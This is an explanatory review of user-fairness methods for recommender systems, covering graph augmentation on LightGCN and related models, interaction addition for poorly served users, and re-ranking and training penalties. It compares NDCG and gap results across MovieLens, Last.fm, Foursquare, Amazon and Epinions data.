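| Rule | Applies to | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Zero NDCG | users | those with no relevant item in their top 10 |
| Furthest | users | those with the longest average path to the advantaged group |
| Recency | users | those with the most recent activity |
| Item preference | items | those the disadvantaged group favours most, relative to all users |
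| Timelessness | items | those with the longest time between their first and last recorded choice |
| PageRank | items | those in the most influential positions in the graph |

The user rules, except zero NDCG, keep 35 per cent of the disadvantaged group, and the item rules keep 20 per cent of the catalogue. Combining one rule of each type leaves about 7 per cent of the user-item pairs on MovieLens. In the original experiments on a small Last.fm sample, using the method without any rule increased LightGCN's gender gap by 164 per cent, even on the validation items it was optimising for. With the zero-NDCG rule, the gap shrank by 41 per cent.

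### Results on films and music

For each model and dataset, Boratto and colleagues report the rule that gave the smallest gap on the validation items. Scores from their experiments are NDCG@10 in per cent, so 12.54 means 0.1254, and gaps are in percentage points. The scores for women and men below are calculated from the overall score and the gap, assuming that men still had the higher score.

| MovieLens-1M, gender | NDCG | Gap | Women (derived) | Men (derived) |
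|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 12.54 → 13.00 | 1.70 → 0.06 | 11.32 → 12.96 | 13.02 → 13.02 |
| SGL | 12.51 → 13.01 | 1.78 → 0.03 | 11.23 → 12.99 | 13.01 → 13.02 |
| HMLET | 12.19 → 12.65 | 1.49 → 0.16 | 11.12 → 12.54 | 12.61 → 12.70 |
| NGCF | 13.44 → 13.72 | 2.27 → 1.25 | 11.81 → 12.82 | 14.08 → 14.07 |
| NCL | 12.36 → 12.53 | 1.93 → 1.23 | 10.98 → 11.65 | 12.91 → 12.88 |
| XSimGCL | 12.03 → 12.16 | 1.71 → 1.13 | 10.80 → 11.35 | 12.51 → 12.48 |
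| DirectAU | 10.24 → 10.24 | 1.27 → 1.27 | 9.33 → 9.33 | 10.60 → 10.60 |
| SVD-GCN | 13.20 → 6.13 | 2.20 → 0.41 | 11.62 → 5.84 | 13.82 → 6.25 |
| AutoCF | 7.14 → 0.04 | 0.77 → 0.01 | 6.59 → 0.03 | 7.36 → 0.04 |

The method works as intended in the first six models. Women's accuracy rises by 5 to 16 per cent, while men's hardly changes. Since women are 28 per cent of the users, LightGCN's gain of 1.64 points for women raises overall accuracy by 0.46 points, or 3.7 per cent. Closing the gap this way avoids levelling down, because nobody has to get worse recommendations.

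LightGCN's remaining gap of 0.06 points is probably partly luck. If individual NDCG scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the gap between 1,709 women and 4,331 men has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a gap of 0.06 is statistically indistinguishable from one of 0.5. The 2023 experiments are another reason for caution, because the method completely closed LightGCN's gender gap on MovieLens for the validation items but left a gap of 1.4 points for the test items.

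The results for age on the same dataset are similar. LightGCN's NDCG rises from 12.54 to 13.06, and the gap between the two age groups falls from 2.07 to 0.92. If the younger group has the higher score, as it did in 2023, the older group's score rises by about 10 per cent and the younger group's stays the same.

On Last.FM-1M, fairness also improves a lot, but overall accuracy sometimes falls. Under LightGCN, the gender gap narrows from 2.95 to 1.39, while NDCG falls 0.8 per cent, from 17.27 to 17.14. Because the average fell as the gap narrowed, the better-served group must have lost accuracy. If that group was men, their score fell from 17.90 to 17.44 and women's rose from 14.95 to 16.05. New edges for one group can evidently harm the other, as the change in Cleo's embedding suggests. HMLET, which combines linear and nonlinear steps, loses 0.9 per cent in NDCG and narrows its gender gap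 from 3.09 to 1.18. NCL, which adds a contrastive loss, gains 0.9 per cent and narrows its gap from 1.77 to 0.45.

The next table compares age groups on Last.FM-1M with gender groups in the Foursquare Tokyo data.

| Model | Last.FM-1M, age: NDCG | Gap | Tokyo, gender: NDCG | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 17.27 → 17.42 | 2.28 → 1.41 | 8.69 → 8.61 | 0.31 → 0.08 |
| SGL | 19.82 → 20.14 | 3.04 → 2.13 | 9.41 → 10.11 | 0.15 → 1.38 |
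| HMLET | 18.32 → 18.12 | 3.04 → 1.95 | 8.85 → 9.12 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| NGCF | 17.98 → 17.98 | 2.89 → 2.89 | 9.24 → 9.39 | 0.36 → 0.55 |
| NCL | 14.88 → 15.06 | 2.73 → 1.69 | 9.10 → 9.06 | 0.29 → 0.31 |
| XSimGCL | 21.14 → 21.51 | 2.99 → 1.65 | 9.82 → 10.26 | 0.17 → 0.88 |
| DirectAU | 17.09 → 17.09 | 2.19 → 2.17 | 7.47 → 7.47 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| SVD-GCN | 19.07 → 14.99 | 3.00 → 2.53 | 9.14 → 5.40 | 0.23 → 0.95 |
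| AutoCF | 19.43 → 19.81 | 3.16 → 2.02 | 7.05 → 7.22 | 1.25 → 1.43 |

On Last.FM-1M, the choice of model affects accuracy more than adding edges does. Without added edges, XSimGCL scores 22 per cent higher than LightGCN. Like SLIMElastic in Kang's experiment, XSimGCL has a wider gender gap than LightGCN but serves both genders better. Adding edges to XSimGCL cuts its gender gap from 3.17 to 1.03, so an operator could switch to XSimGCL and then add edges.

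### Why gaps widened on the check-in data

In Tokyo, the gap grew for six of the nine models. In New York, the other Foursquare dataset, it grew for at least seven. NGCF's gap there rose from 0.24 to 1.30 and HMLET's from 0.01 to 0.74. Accuracy often rose at the same time. XSimGCL's NDCG in New York rose from 8.29 to 8.76 while its gap widened from 0.25 to 1.22.

The likely reason is that the method overshoots. It helps whichever group is behind on the validation items, and when the two groups are nearly level, chance can decide which group that is. If the same group is level or ahead on the test items, the extra edges open a gap in its favour. Boratto and colleagues make the related point that the pattern of unfairness can differ between the validation and test sets of a small dataset. They also note that MovieLens and Last.FM-1M had much larger gaps to begin with, which gave the method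 more to correct.

They suggest the graph's structure as a further explanation. Film and music choices form clusters around genres, so new edges can reach women with similar tastes without affecting many men. Visits to venues may not form such clusters. This explanation would fit the success of the "furthest" rule, which works best for users far from the advantaged group in the graph. However, they did not measure clustering directly.

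The way the method selects its final graph causes part of the problem. It starts recording gaps only after it has added some edges, then keeps the graph with the smallest recorded gap, even if that gap is much larger than the original graph's. Boratto and colleagues blame this for two especially bad results in New York. Including the original graph among the options would prevent such cases, but not those where the gap shrinks on the validation items and grows on the test items.

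Attackers can also change edges to increase unfairness between user groups, and Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues found in *Comprehensive Assessment of Robustness in Fairness of GNN-based Recommender Systems against Attacks* that a limited number of changes can be enough.

On the fifth dataset, from the clothing rental site Rent the Runway, the method had almost no effect on most models. Users have fewer than nine interactions each on average, and the best untreated model has an NDCG of only 1.03. Under LightGCN, the gap of 0.26 between age groups is large relative to the accuracy of 0.81, but the method changed neither figure.

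### The collapse of SVD-GCN and AutoCF

SVD-GCN lost accuracy on every dataset. Its NDCG fell by 54 per cent on MovieLens and about 20 per cent on Last.FM-1M. The model uses singular value decomposition to break the whole interaction table down into its main patterns, then multiplies these patterns by trained weights to get the embeddings, rather than passing embeddings along edges. Adding edges changes the patterns, but the frozen weights still fit the old ones. Boratto and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may have caused the losses. If so, a model can be accurate before augmentation and still be a poor candidate for it.

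AutoCF's result on MovieLens is more extreme. Its gender gap fell from 0.77 to 0.01, the smallest gap in the experiment, because its NDCG fell from 7.14 to 0.04 and almost no users were recommended a relevant film. With age as the attribute, AutoCF lost only 8 per cent of its accuracy on MovieLens. On Last.FM-1M, it gained accuracy while its gender gap fell from 3.31 to 0.63.

Boratto and colleagues do not explain this collapse, but nothing in the procedure guards against it. The loss in both papers has terms for the gap and the distance from the original graph but none for accuracy, although their project page describes an objective with a separate utility term. If a set of added edges ruins the recommendations for both groups, the gap falls to zero and the selection rule ranks that graph above all others. An operator could prevent this by rejecting any graph that lowers validation NDCG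 by more than, say, 1 per cent.

DirectAU's training objective makes the method stop after adding only a few edges, so neither accuracy nor the gap changes. NGCF on Last.FM-1M also barely changed. These results lower the method's average effect but harm no users, whereas anyone who deployed the augmented AutoCF based on its gap alone would have a useless recommender.

### Whether the accuracy gain is free

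LightGCN gains 3.7 per cent on MovieLens, but the augmented model uses information that the base model was not trained on, so the gain does not show that fairness comes without a loss of accuracy. The base model learns from the first 70 per cent of each user's choices and uses the next 10 per cent, the validation items, only to decide when to stop training. The augmentation method chooses which edges to add by checking which ones move those validation items up the lists. On MovieLens, that gives it about 100,000 additional choices, one for every seven in the training set.

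A fair comparison would train the base model on the same data, but Boratto and colleagues do not report one. If retraining LightGCN on both the training and validation items raised its NDCG by more than 3.7 per cent, the augmented model's gain would become a loss. If it rose by 5 per cent, for example, the base model would score 13.17, and the augmented model's 13.00 would be 1.3 per cent lower.

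Evidence from other models shows that such a rise is possible but not certain. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, retrained SASRec, a model that predicts a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones, after adding the validation data to its training set:

| Data and split | NDCG@10 before | After retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty, one cut-off date for all users | 0.022 | 0.040 | +82% |
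| Amazon Beauty, last item of each user | 0.059 | 0.065 | +10% |
| Diginetica, one cut-off date for all users | 0.149 | 0.160 | +7% |
| Diginetica, last item of each user | 0.181 | 0.157 | −13% |

Diginetica is a dataset of online shopping sessions. The first and third rows test every choice after the cut-off date, one at a time. The gain on Beauty is large partly because retraining lets the model use choices made shortly before the test period. Boratto and colleagues split each user's history separately. Their method is closer to the rows that test each user's last item, and the results in those rows differ in direction.

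*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (2026) found that NDCG rose with the amount of training data on most datasets, and steeply on MovieLens, but it found no convincing improvement on Last.fm. That would fit the finding that LightGCN gained more overall accuracy from augmentation on MovieLens than on Last.FM-1M. But the best NDCG in those Last.fm experiments was only about 0.005, so they are weak evidence about a model that scores 0.17.

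Another test would take less compute because it needs no retraining. LightGCN can compute embeddings for any graph, so one could keep the weights frozen and add everyone's real validation choices as edges. If this raised accuracy as much as the learned edges do, the learned edges would have no advantage in accuracy. Adding real validation choices only for women would show how much of the fairness gain comes from the extra data.

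Tests on other models suggest that the added edges contain little general information about taste. Boratto and colleagues took the graph that had worked best for SGL on MovieLens and retrained seven other recommenders on it. The gender gap widened for six of them and stayed the same for the seventh. The NDCG of BPR-trained matrix factorisation fell by 4.9 per cent, from 12.22 to 11.62, and its gap grew from 1.73 to 2.16. With XSimGCL's graph on Last.FM-1M, the gap again widened for six of the seven. If the new edges stood for films that women would enjoy, they should have helped other models too. They seem instead to correct the output of one model with its weights frozen.

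This weakens the claim that the method also improves accuracy more than the claim that it improves fairness. Retraining with extra data would probably help men as well as women, so there is little reason to expect it to close a gap of 1.70 points by itself. In the original experiments, the team also avoided inflating test scores by removing from the test set any of a user's hidden choices that matched a new edge.

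An operator still has to choose how to use the most recent data. Retraining on them should keep the model up to date for everyone, while holding them back to choose edges uses them to benefit the disadvantaged group. Every new edge also depends on the frozen weights, so the operator has to repeat the search after each retraining, and the search requires users' gender or age.

### Adding interactions for individual users

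Baidya and colleagues add interactions without using gender or age. They look for individual users whom LightGCN serves badly. Unlike Boratto and colleagues, they retrain the model after changing the graph.

They start with users who have few interactions or a low NDCG on their own training items. A second recommender, DualVAE, then proposes unseen items for each of these users. The number of items added for user $u$ is

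$$n_u=10\sqrt{\frac{\text{average interactions per user}}{\text{interactions of }u}}$$

A user of average activity gets 10 new interactions, and one with a quarter of that activity gets 20. Baidya and colleagues retrain LightGCN with the additions for one user at a time. They keep the user as a candidate if either that user's NDCG or the total NDCG over all users improves. Finally, they replace DualVAE's suggestions with LightGCN's own top predictions, add these for all candidates together and retrain once more.

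| Dataset and users | NDCG@10, LightGCN | With added interactions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, all | 0.1843 | 0.1993 | +8.1% |
| MovieLens-100K, candidates | 0.1629 | 0.2163 | +32.8% |
| Amazon Beauty, all | 0.0262 | 0.0645 | +146% |
| Amazon Beauty, candidates | 0.0084 | 0.0240 | +186% |
| MovieLens-1M, all | 0.1324 | 0.1325 | +0.1% |
| MovieLens-1M, candidates | 0.0835 | 0.0879 | +5.3% |

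On MovieLens-100K, a sample of 943 users, screening reduced the candidate users from 372 to 27. When Baidya and colleagues skipped this step and added interactions for all 372, those users' NDCG fell by 13 per cent, and so did everyone else's. Adding invented interactions can therefore harm the users it is meant to help. Screening takes a lot of computation, however, because it requires retraining the model once for each candidate.

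The two larger overall gains are questionable. On MovieLens-100K, adding edges for 27 users raised the average NDCG of the other 916 by 7.5 per cent, which is surprisingly large for perhaps a few hundred new edges among about 78,000. On Amazon Beauty, overall accuracy more than doubled, which suggests that the original LightGCN, without the added edges, was poorly tuned for such sparse data.

Candidate selection may also have inflated the results. Baidya and colleagues mention no validation set. They say that the initial NDCG comes from the training data, but the gains they report for the screening step match the differences in their test results. If they chose candidates by test scores, some of the improvement comes from picking users who happened to do better on the test items. Selecting candidates on a separate validation set would show whether the results are inflated.

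The MovieLens-1M estimate is the most believable, because LightGCN's starting score there is close to what other teams report. Overall accuracy stays the same and the candidates gain 5.3 per cent, but their NDCG is still a third below the average for all users.

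## Re-ranking recommendations to serve active and inactive users equally

Re-ranking changes a recommender's output without changing its data or model, unlike graph augmentation, which changes the data. The base model supplies a long list of candidates for each user, and the re-ranker chooses a new top K from that list. An operator can therefore use a re-ranker with any recommender that scores items.

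Li, Chen and colleagues re-ranked recommendations in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* to narrow the accuracy gap between active and inactive users. They called the most active 5 per cent of Amazon customers advantaged and everyone else disadvantaged. The active customers in their data did get more accurate recommendations, but that is not true everywhere. Neither their base models nor the six in the main replication are graph models. A later test on a graph model was less favourable to re-ranking.

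### The integer programme

Suppose the base model supplies $N$ candidates for each of $n$ users and gives candidate $j$ a score of $S_{ij}$ for user $i$. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if the candidate enters the user's new list and 0 if it does not. The re-ranker solves

$$\max_{W}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{N}W_{ij}S_{ij}$$

subject to

$$\left|\frac{1}{|G_A|}\sum_{i\in G_A}M(W_i)-\frac{1}{|G_D|}\sum_{i\in G_D}M(W_i)\right|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{N}W_{ij}=K,\qquad W_{ij}\in\{0,1\}$$

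Here $M(W_i)$ is the accuracy of user $i$'s list, and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum allowed utility gap between the two groups. Without this cap, the solver would choose each user's $K$ highest-scoring candidates, which is the original list. It meets the cap with the smallest possible loss in predicted score. The re-ranker then sorts the chosen items by their original scores.

Li and colleagues use F1@10 for $M$. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and for a list with $h$ hits it equals $2h/(K+|T_u|)$, where $|T_u|$ is the number of relevant items. Each hit adds the same amount for a given user, so the constraint stays linear. The problem is still NP-complete, so they rely on a commercial solver's fast heuristics, which may miss the best solution.

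An example with two users, Dana (active) and Eli (inactive), shows what the cap does. Each has two relevant items and gets a list of two items chosen from three candidates. One of Eli's relevant items is not among his candidates.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.90, relevant | 0.80, relevant | 0.70 |
| Eli | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45, relevant |

The original lists give Dana an F1 of 1 and Eli an F1 of 0. With a cap of 0.5, the solver can replace the second item with the third in either Dana's list, which lowers the total predicted score by 0.10, or Eli's, which lowers it by 0.05. It changes Eli's list, so his F1 rises to 0.5 and Dana's stays at 1. Tightening the cap to 0 requires both changes and only adds levelling down, since Dana's F1 falls to 0.5 and Eli's doesn't improve further.

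### Results on Amazon purchases

Li and colleagues tested the re-ranker on purchases of beauty products, groceries and health products. Their four base models were two forms of matrix factorisation, the neural network NeuMF, and STAMP, which predicts from a user's recent sequence of choices. They measured user activity in three ways. The table shows NDCG@10 for NeuMF on groceries.

| Top 5% of customers by | All | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Gap |
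|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of purchases | 0.3886 → 0.4009 | 0.6834 → 0.5002 | 0.3613 → 0.3917 | 0.3221 → 0.1085 |
| Total spending | 0.3886 → 0.3984 | 0.6402 → 0.4155 | 0.3659 → 0.3969 | 0.2743 → 0.0186 |
| Most expensive purchase | 0.3886 → 0.3898 | 0.5148 → 0.3879 | 0.3807 → 0.3900 | 0.1341 → 0.0021 |

When customers are grouped by number of purchases, accuracy falls by 27 per cent for active customers, rises by 8 per cent for the others, and rises by 3.2 per cent overall. With this grouping, overall NDCG rises for every combination of model and dataset, by 0.4 to 3.3 per cent, and the gap between the two groups shrinks by 59 per cent on average.

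The overall gain depends on how the groups are defined, even when their size stays the same. Customers who once bought something expensive are less clearly active than those who buy often, and NeuMF favours them less. The re-ranker therefore has a smaller gap to close, and the gain shrinks to 0.3 per cent.

When Li and colleagues tightened the cap on the accuracy gap between active and inactive customers for NeuMF on grocery data, accuracy fell further for active customers and rose further for inactive ones. When they allowed no gap in F1, active customers could have a lower NDCG than inactive ones.

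### What the re-ranker has to know

To apply the cap, the solver has to calculate $M$, which depends on which candidates are relevant. In the example, it can help Eli only because the test data show that his third candidate is a hit. A live system lacks this information, since the hidden items in a test stand for choices that users have not made yet.

*Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, the 2022 replication by Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues, lists Li and colleagues' original method among those that assume access to relevance labels. In the original published results, when customers were grouped by their most expensive purchase, NeuMF's remaining F1 gaps on the test data were 2.00, 1.00 and 4.00 percentage points. A cap calculated from training data would rarely leave such round gaps on the test data, so the solver probably used the test labels.

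Anyone with the test labels could improve recommendations for both groups by moving each user's relevant candidates to the top, so the accuracy gains on Amazon purchases are not evidence that fairness improves accuracy. Boratto and colleagues' augmentation method has a milder form of this problem because it uses validation labels but not test labels.

The replication withheld the test labels and estimated relevance from the training data and the base model's predictions. It covered eight datasets, six base models and two ways of grouping users, 96 combinations in all. The base models were NeuMF, matrix factorisation with the BPR loss, two other kinds of matrix factorisation (PF and WMF), a most-popular baseline and VAECF, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs each user's history. On average, the gap shrank by 42 per cent and NDCG rose by 4.4 per cent.

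The benefit remained without the labels, but it varied across datasets. The gap reductions were smallest on the two Amazon datasets, toys and office products, which also had the fewest interactions per user, about 15. Across all eight datasets, the gap reduction correlated with the number of interactions per user, at 0.72 for groups based on activity. Relevance estimates are probably better when there is more data per user, but eight datasets are too few to confirm this.

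### Where the average gain comes from

NeuMF's results on Epinions, a product review site, show how the gap between user groups can narrow while the average rises. The last column gives each group's change in NDCG multiplied by its share of users.

| Group | NDCG@10 before | After | Change | Effect on overall NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active 5% | 0.0865 | 0.0548 | −37% | −0.0016 |
| Other 95% | 0.0429 | 0.0485 | +13% | +0.0053 |
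| All | 0.0451 | 0.0488 | +8.2% | +0.0037 |

An active user loses nearly six times as much as an inactive user gains, but there are 19 inactive users for every active one.

Inactive users can gain without active users losing, because any number of users can get the same item and re-ranking one person's list does not affect anyone else's. If the operator kept the new lists for inactive users and restored the original lists for active ones, overall NDCG would be 0.0504, a gain of 12 per cent instead of 8. The gap would then narrow only from 0.0436 to 0.0380, because most of the reported reduction comes from making active users' recommendations worse.

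It is less clear why inactive users gain at all. The base model already places its highest-scoring items at the top, and a re-ranker without labels has no obvious way to find more of a user's hidden items. The replication team attributes the gain to less popular items moving up the lists. But on Epinions, re-ranking increased the number of long-tail items among NeuMF's 26,770 recommendations only from 237 to 239. Recommendations may have shifted among the more popular items, but the average accuracy gain needs an independent rerun before an operator relies on it.

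### Why group size decides the sign

Overall NDCG weights each group by its size, so as the advantaged group's share grows, disadvantaged users must gain more to offset each point that an advantaged user loses. On Epinions, NeuMF's inactive users gained 0.18 points for each point that an active user lost. The first row of the next table shows this actual result, and the other rows apply the same gains and losses to advantaged groups of other sizes.

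| Advantaged group's share of users | Gain needed per point lost | Change in overall NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | +8.2% |
| 20% | 0.25 | −3.6% |
| 71.7%, like men in MovieLens-1M | 2.53 | −29% |

Each individual is treated the same way across the three rows. A re-ranker can seem to leave overall accuracy unchanged when it reduces accuracy only for a small elite, but the same reduction for each member of a majority would seem to lower overall accuracy substantially.

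The replication also tested a larger advantaged group, the 20 per cent of users with the most popular items in their histories. An item counts as popular if it is among the top 20 per cent by number of interactions. Each cell in the table gives the reduction in the gap, then the change in overall NDCG.

| Base model | Epinions, most active 5% | Epinions, 20% with most popular items | Last.fm, 20% with most popular items |
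|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 72%, −0.3% | 11%, −1.0% | 6%, −1.0% |
| BPR | 73%, +6.4% | 21%, −0.7% | 9%, −2.1% |
| PF | 67%, +13.4% | 30%, +3.4% | 97%, −3.0% |
| WMF | 53%, +8.5% | 17%, +2.1% | 55%, +4.7% |
| NeuMF | 86%, +8.2% | 19%, +1.3% | 37%, −2.2% |
| VAECF | 92%, +3.8% | 59%, −1.8% | 97%, −4.3% |

On Epinions, enlarging the advantaged group from 5 to 20 per cent of users reduces the fairness gains under every model, and three of the six models lose accuracy. On Last.fm, five of the six lose accuracy. NeuMF's disadvantaged users there gain 0.15 points for each point the advantaged users lose, which would more than offset the loss if the advantaged group were 5 per cent of users but is too little at 20 per cent. WMF's disadvantaged users gain 0.58 points for each point lost, so its overall accuracy rises. VAECF closes nearly the whole gap between the two groups on Last.fm but loses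 the most accuracy.

The groups in this comparison differ in both size and definition. A cleaner test would vary only size, by comparing the most active 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the same users. Li and colleagues' three groupings vary only the definition and keep size constant. Across them, the overall gain shrank but stayed positive. This is consistent with the view that group size determines whether overall accuracy rises or falls, while the initial gap between groups limits how much it can change.

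A fixed cut-off can also create groups that barely differ. On Last.fm, the most active 5 per cent of users had about 27 training interactions each, compared with 24 for the rest, according to the replication's counts. On Epinions the figures were 91 and 24. Under PF and NeuMF, the Last.fm listeners treated as advantaged got worse recommendations than everyone else, and the re-ranker left the lists unchanged. An operator should check that the active group is better served before trying to equalise recommendation quality.

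### Re-ranking and training methods on a graph model

*In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests re-ranking on NGCF, the graph model that LightGCN simplifies, and compares it with two methods that act during training. S-DRO is designed to lower the training loss of the worse-served group. In-UCDS, the paper's own method, has the model learn about inactive users from similar active ones. Gowalla is a dataset of visits to places.

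| Data and method | NDCG@10, all | Active | Inactive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions, NGCF | 0.4200 | 0.4638 | 0.4177 | 0.0461 |
| with re-ranking | 0.4196 (−0.1%) | 0.4462 | 0.4182 | 0.0280 |
| with S-DRO | 0.4200 (0.0%) | 0.4552 | 0.4181 | 0.0371 |
| with In-UCDS | 0.4339 (+3.3%) | 0.4418 | 0.4335 | 0.0083 |
| MovieLens, NGCF | 0.5157 | 0.5504 | 0.5139 | 0.0365 |
| with re-ranking | 0.5221 (+1.2%) | 0.5374 | 0.5213 | 0.0161 |
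| with S-DRO | 0.5147 (−0.2%) | 0.5479 | 0.5130 | 0.0349 |
| with In-UCDS | 0.5370 (+4.1%) | 0.5422 | 0.5368 | 0.0054 |
| Gowalla, NGCF | 0.4134 | 0.5179 | 0.4079 | 0.1100 |
| with re-ranking | 0.4090 (−1.1%) | 0.4862 | 0.4049 | 0.0813 |
| with S-DRO | 0.4108 (−0.6%) | 0.5022 | 0.4060 | 0.0962 |
| with In-UCDS | 0.4597 (+11.2%) | 0.5086 | 0.4533 | 0.0553 |

With this graph model, re-ranking noticeably benefits inactive users only on MovieLens. On Epinions they gain almost nothing, and the gap between active and inactive users narrows because active users lose 4 per cent of their accuracy. On Gowalla both groups lose accuracy, but active users lose more, so the gap narrows by a quarter. Although only about 5 per cent of users are active, overall accuracy falls slightly on two of the three datasets.

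In-UCDS starts by finding active users who resemble each inactive user $u$. It builds a network of $u$ and all the active users, in which the weight $H_{vw}$ between two people is the number of items they have both chosen. It then looks for a tightly connected cluster by solving

$$\max_x\ x^\top(H-\alpha I_{\setminus u})x,\qquad x_v\ge0,\quad \sum_v x_v=1$$

The value $x_v$ measures how strongly person $v$ belongs to the cluster. The matrix $I_{\setminus u}$ has a 1 on its diagonal for everyone except $u$, so a sufficiently large $\alpha$ penalises the others enough to guarantee that $u$ is in the cluster. The method keeps the three active users with the highest values, $C_u$, and adds a term to the training loss:

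$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{base}}+\frac{\beta}{|G_D|}\sum_{u\in G_D}\Big\lVert e_u-\tfrac13\sum_{v\in C_u}e_v\Big\rVert^2$$

This pulls each inactive user's embedding towards the average of the three. Active users have left more data, so their embeddings are likely to be a better guide to taste than the inactive user's few choices.

The clustering step improved NeuMF's accuracy on Epinions. NDCG was 0.4017 with the full method, 0.3783 when Han and colleagues instead picked the three active users with the most items in common, and 0.3606 for the untreated model. Counting shared items favours people who happen to have chosen the same popular things, while clustering also accounts for how the active users relate to one another.

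These results show that a method can narrow the activity gap on a graph model and raise overall accuracy, with most of the improvement going to inactive users. Accuracy for active users still falls by 1 to 5 per cent. As with FairDDA, however, the results lack the right baseline, a model that pulls every user towards similar users. Such a model might raise accuracy for both groups, and only a comparison with it would show how much accuracy is lost by focusing on inactive users.

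The size of the gains is also uncertain. Han and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. Their overall score for In-UCDS on Gowalla does not match their group scores, which imply an overall score of about 0.456, or a gain of 10 per cent. Their NDCG for untreated NeuMF on Epinions is eight times the score in the 2022 replication, which used a dataset of the same size. This is probably because they ranked each hidden item against only a small sample of other items, as Li and colleagues did with a sample of 100, which is much easier than ranking the whole catalogue.

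Later work by the same group still focuses on training. *Intra- and Inter-group Optimal Transport for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total distance, to compensate for inactive users' lack of data. It also proposes a metric that flags cases in which both groups get poor recommendations. The ordinary utility gap does not detect these cases, as the re-ranking result on Gowalla illustrates. A *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025) for In-UCDS has the same two-stage design. The closest recent evidence for LightGCN is Baidya and colleagues' work on individual users.

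### Adding a constraint on item exposure

Sellers have an interest in the lists too, and a rule that protects them can change what users get. Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo (2022), in *CPFair*, replaced the cap on the utility gap with a penalty and added a second penalty for unequal exposure of items:

$$\max_W\ \sum_{i,j}W_{ij}S_{ij}-\lambda_1\,\text{DCF}-\lambda_2\,\text{DPF}$$

DCF is the active users' NDCG minus the inactive users', and DPF is the exposure of the most popular 20 per cent of items minus that of the rest. Both penalties are sums over separate recommendations, so the re-ranker needs no integer-programming solver. It gives each candidate a new score and picks the best $K$:

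$$\hat S_{ui}=S_{ui}+\lambda_1\,g_u\,M(u,i)+\lambda_2\,h_i\,E(u,i)$$

$M(u,i)$ is the candidate's contribution to NDCG, calculated on training data, and $E(u,i)$ is its contribution to exposure. The sign $g_u$ is +1 for inactive users and −1 for active ones, while $h_i$ is +1 for long-tail items and −1 for popular ones. For an active user, the first adjustment therefore lowers the scores of the candidates that the algorithm rates most relevant, so the method is designed to narrow the gap partly by making active users' recommendations worse.

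The table shows two of the base models on Gowalla.

| Model and penalty | NDCG@10, all | Active | Inactive | Long-tail share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PF, none | 0.0592 | 0.0685 | 0.0587 | 29.7% |
| PF, users only | 0.0662 (+11.8%) | 0.0617 | 0.0664 | 29.9% |
| PF, items only | 0.0570 (−3.7%) | 0.0688 | 0.0564 | 50.5% |
| PF, both | 0.0618 (+4.4%) | 0.0585 | 0.0620 | 51.2% |
| NeuMF, none | 0.0563 | 0.1061 | 0.0537 | 7.6% |
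| NeuMF, users only | 0.0585 (+3.9%) | 0.0897 | 0.0568 | 7.6% |
| NeuMF, items only | 0.0552 (−2.0%) | 0.1049 | 0.0526 | 11.3% |
| NeuMF, both | 0.0583 (+3.6%) | 0.0889 | 0.0566 | 11.3% |

The user penalty hardly affects which kinds of items get exposure. However, under PF, the item penalty, which is meant to be fair to sellers, lowers accuracy by 4 per cent for inactive users without harming active users, which widens the gap between the two groups.

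Each model is more accurate with both penalties than with neither, because the gain from the user penalty outweighs the loss from the item penalty. Adding the item penalty to the user penalty lowers overall NDCG by 6.6 per cent under PF and by 0.3 per cent under NeuMF. PF loses more accuracy because its lists had to change more, with the long-tail share rising by 21 percentage points, compared with less than 4 for NeuMF. Across four base models and all eight datasets, Naghiaei and colleagues report that the item penalty alone lowered accuracy by 2.7 per cent and that both penalties together raised it by 1.3 per cent.

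DCF is a signed difference, which is a flaw because the penalty keeps rewarding the re-ranker after the two groups are level. The effect appears in an extension of the work, *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization in Recommender Systems* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo, 2024), which applied CPFair to the 20 per cent of users with the most popular items. For VAECF on Last.fm, the user penalty cut that group's NDCG from 0.0779 to 0.0002. The other users' NDCG rose from 0.0499 to 0.0672, and overall NDCG fell by only 3 per cent.

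On Epinions, the same penalty turned a gap of 0.0103 in favour of these users into one of 0.0362 against them. Overall NDCG rose by 4.5 per cent, and the combined fairness score of Rahmani and colleagues improved by 12 per cent. An operator who looked only at these two numbers would miss that one user in five had lost two thirds of their accuracy. Penalising the absolute difference would remove the incentive to push the gap past zero. Adding the item penalty on Epinions lowered overall NDCG to 12.6 per cent below that of the untreated model.

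There is evidence that graph models can give long-tail items more exposure without losing accuracy. *PBiLoss* (2025) adds a term to LightGCN's training loss that discourages the model from favouring popular items. This reduced both of the study's measures of popularity bias and modestly raised F1, NDCG and mean average precision. However, the method is not designed to equalise accuracy between active and inactive users.

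## How large the cost is across studies and why it varies

The accuracy losses in these studies should not be averaged together, because closing a utility gap, making two groups' lists alike and hiding gender in the embeddings each require a different change to a recommender. The table sorts the main results by fairness measure. Accuracy is NDCG@10 unless marked, and leakage is the AUC minus 0.5.

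| Measure | Method and base model | Groups | Data | Change in unfairness | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility gap | Added edges, LightGCN | Gender | MovieLens-1M | −96% | +3.7% |
| | Added edges, LightGCN | Gender | Last.FM-1M | −53% | −0.8% |
| | Added edges, LightGCN | Gender | Foursquare Tokyo | −74% | −0.9% |
| | Loss penalty, LightGCN | Gender | MovieLens-1M | −53% | +2.3% (NDCG@50) |
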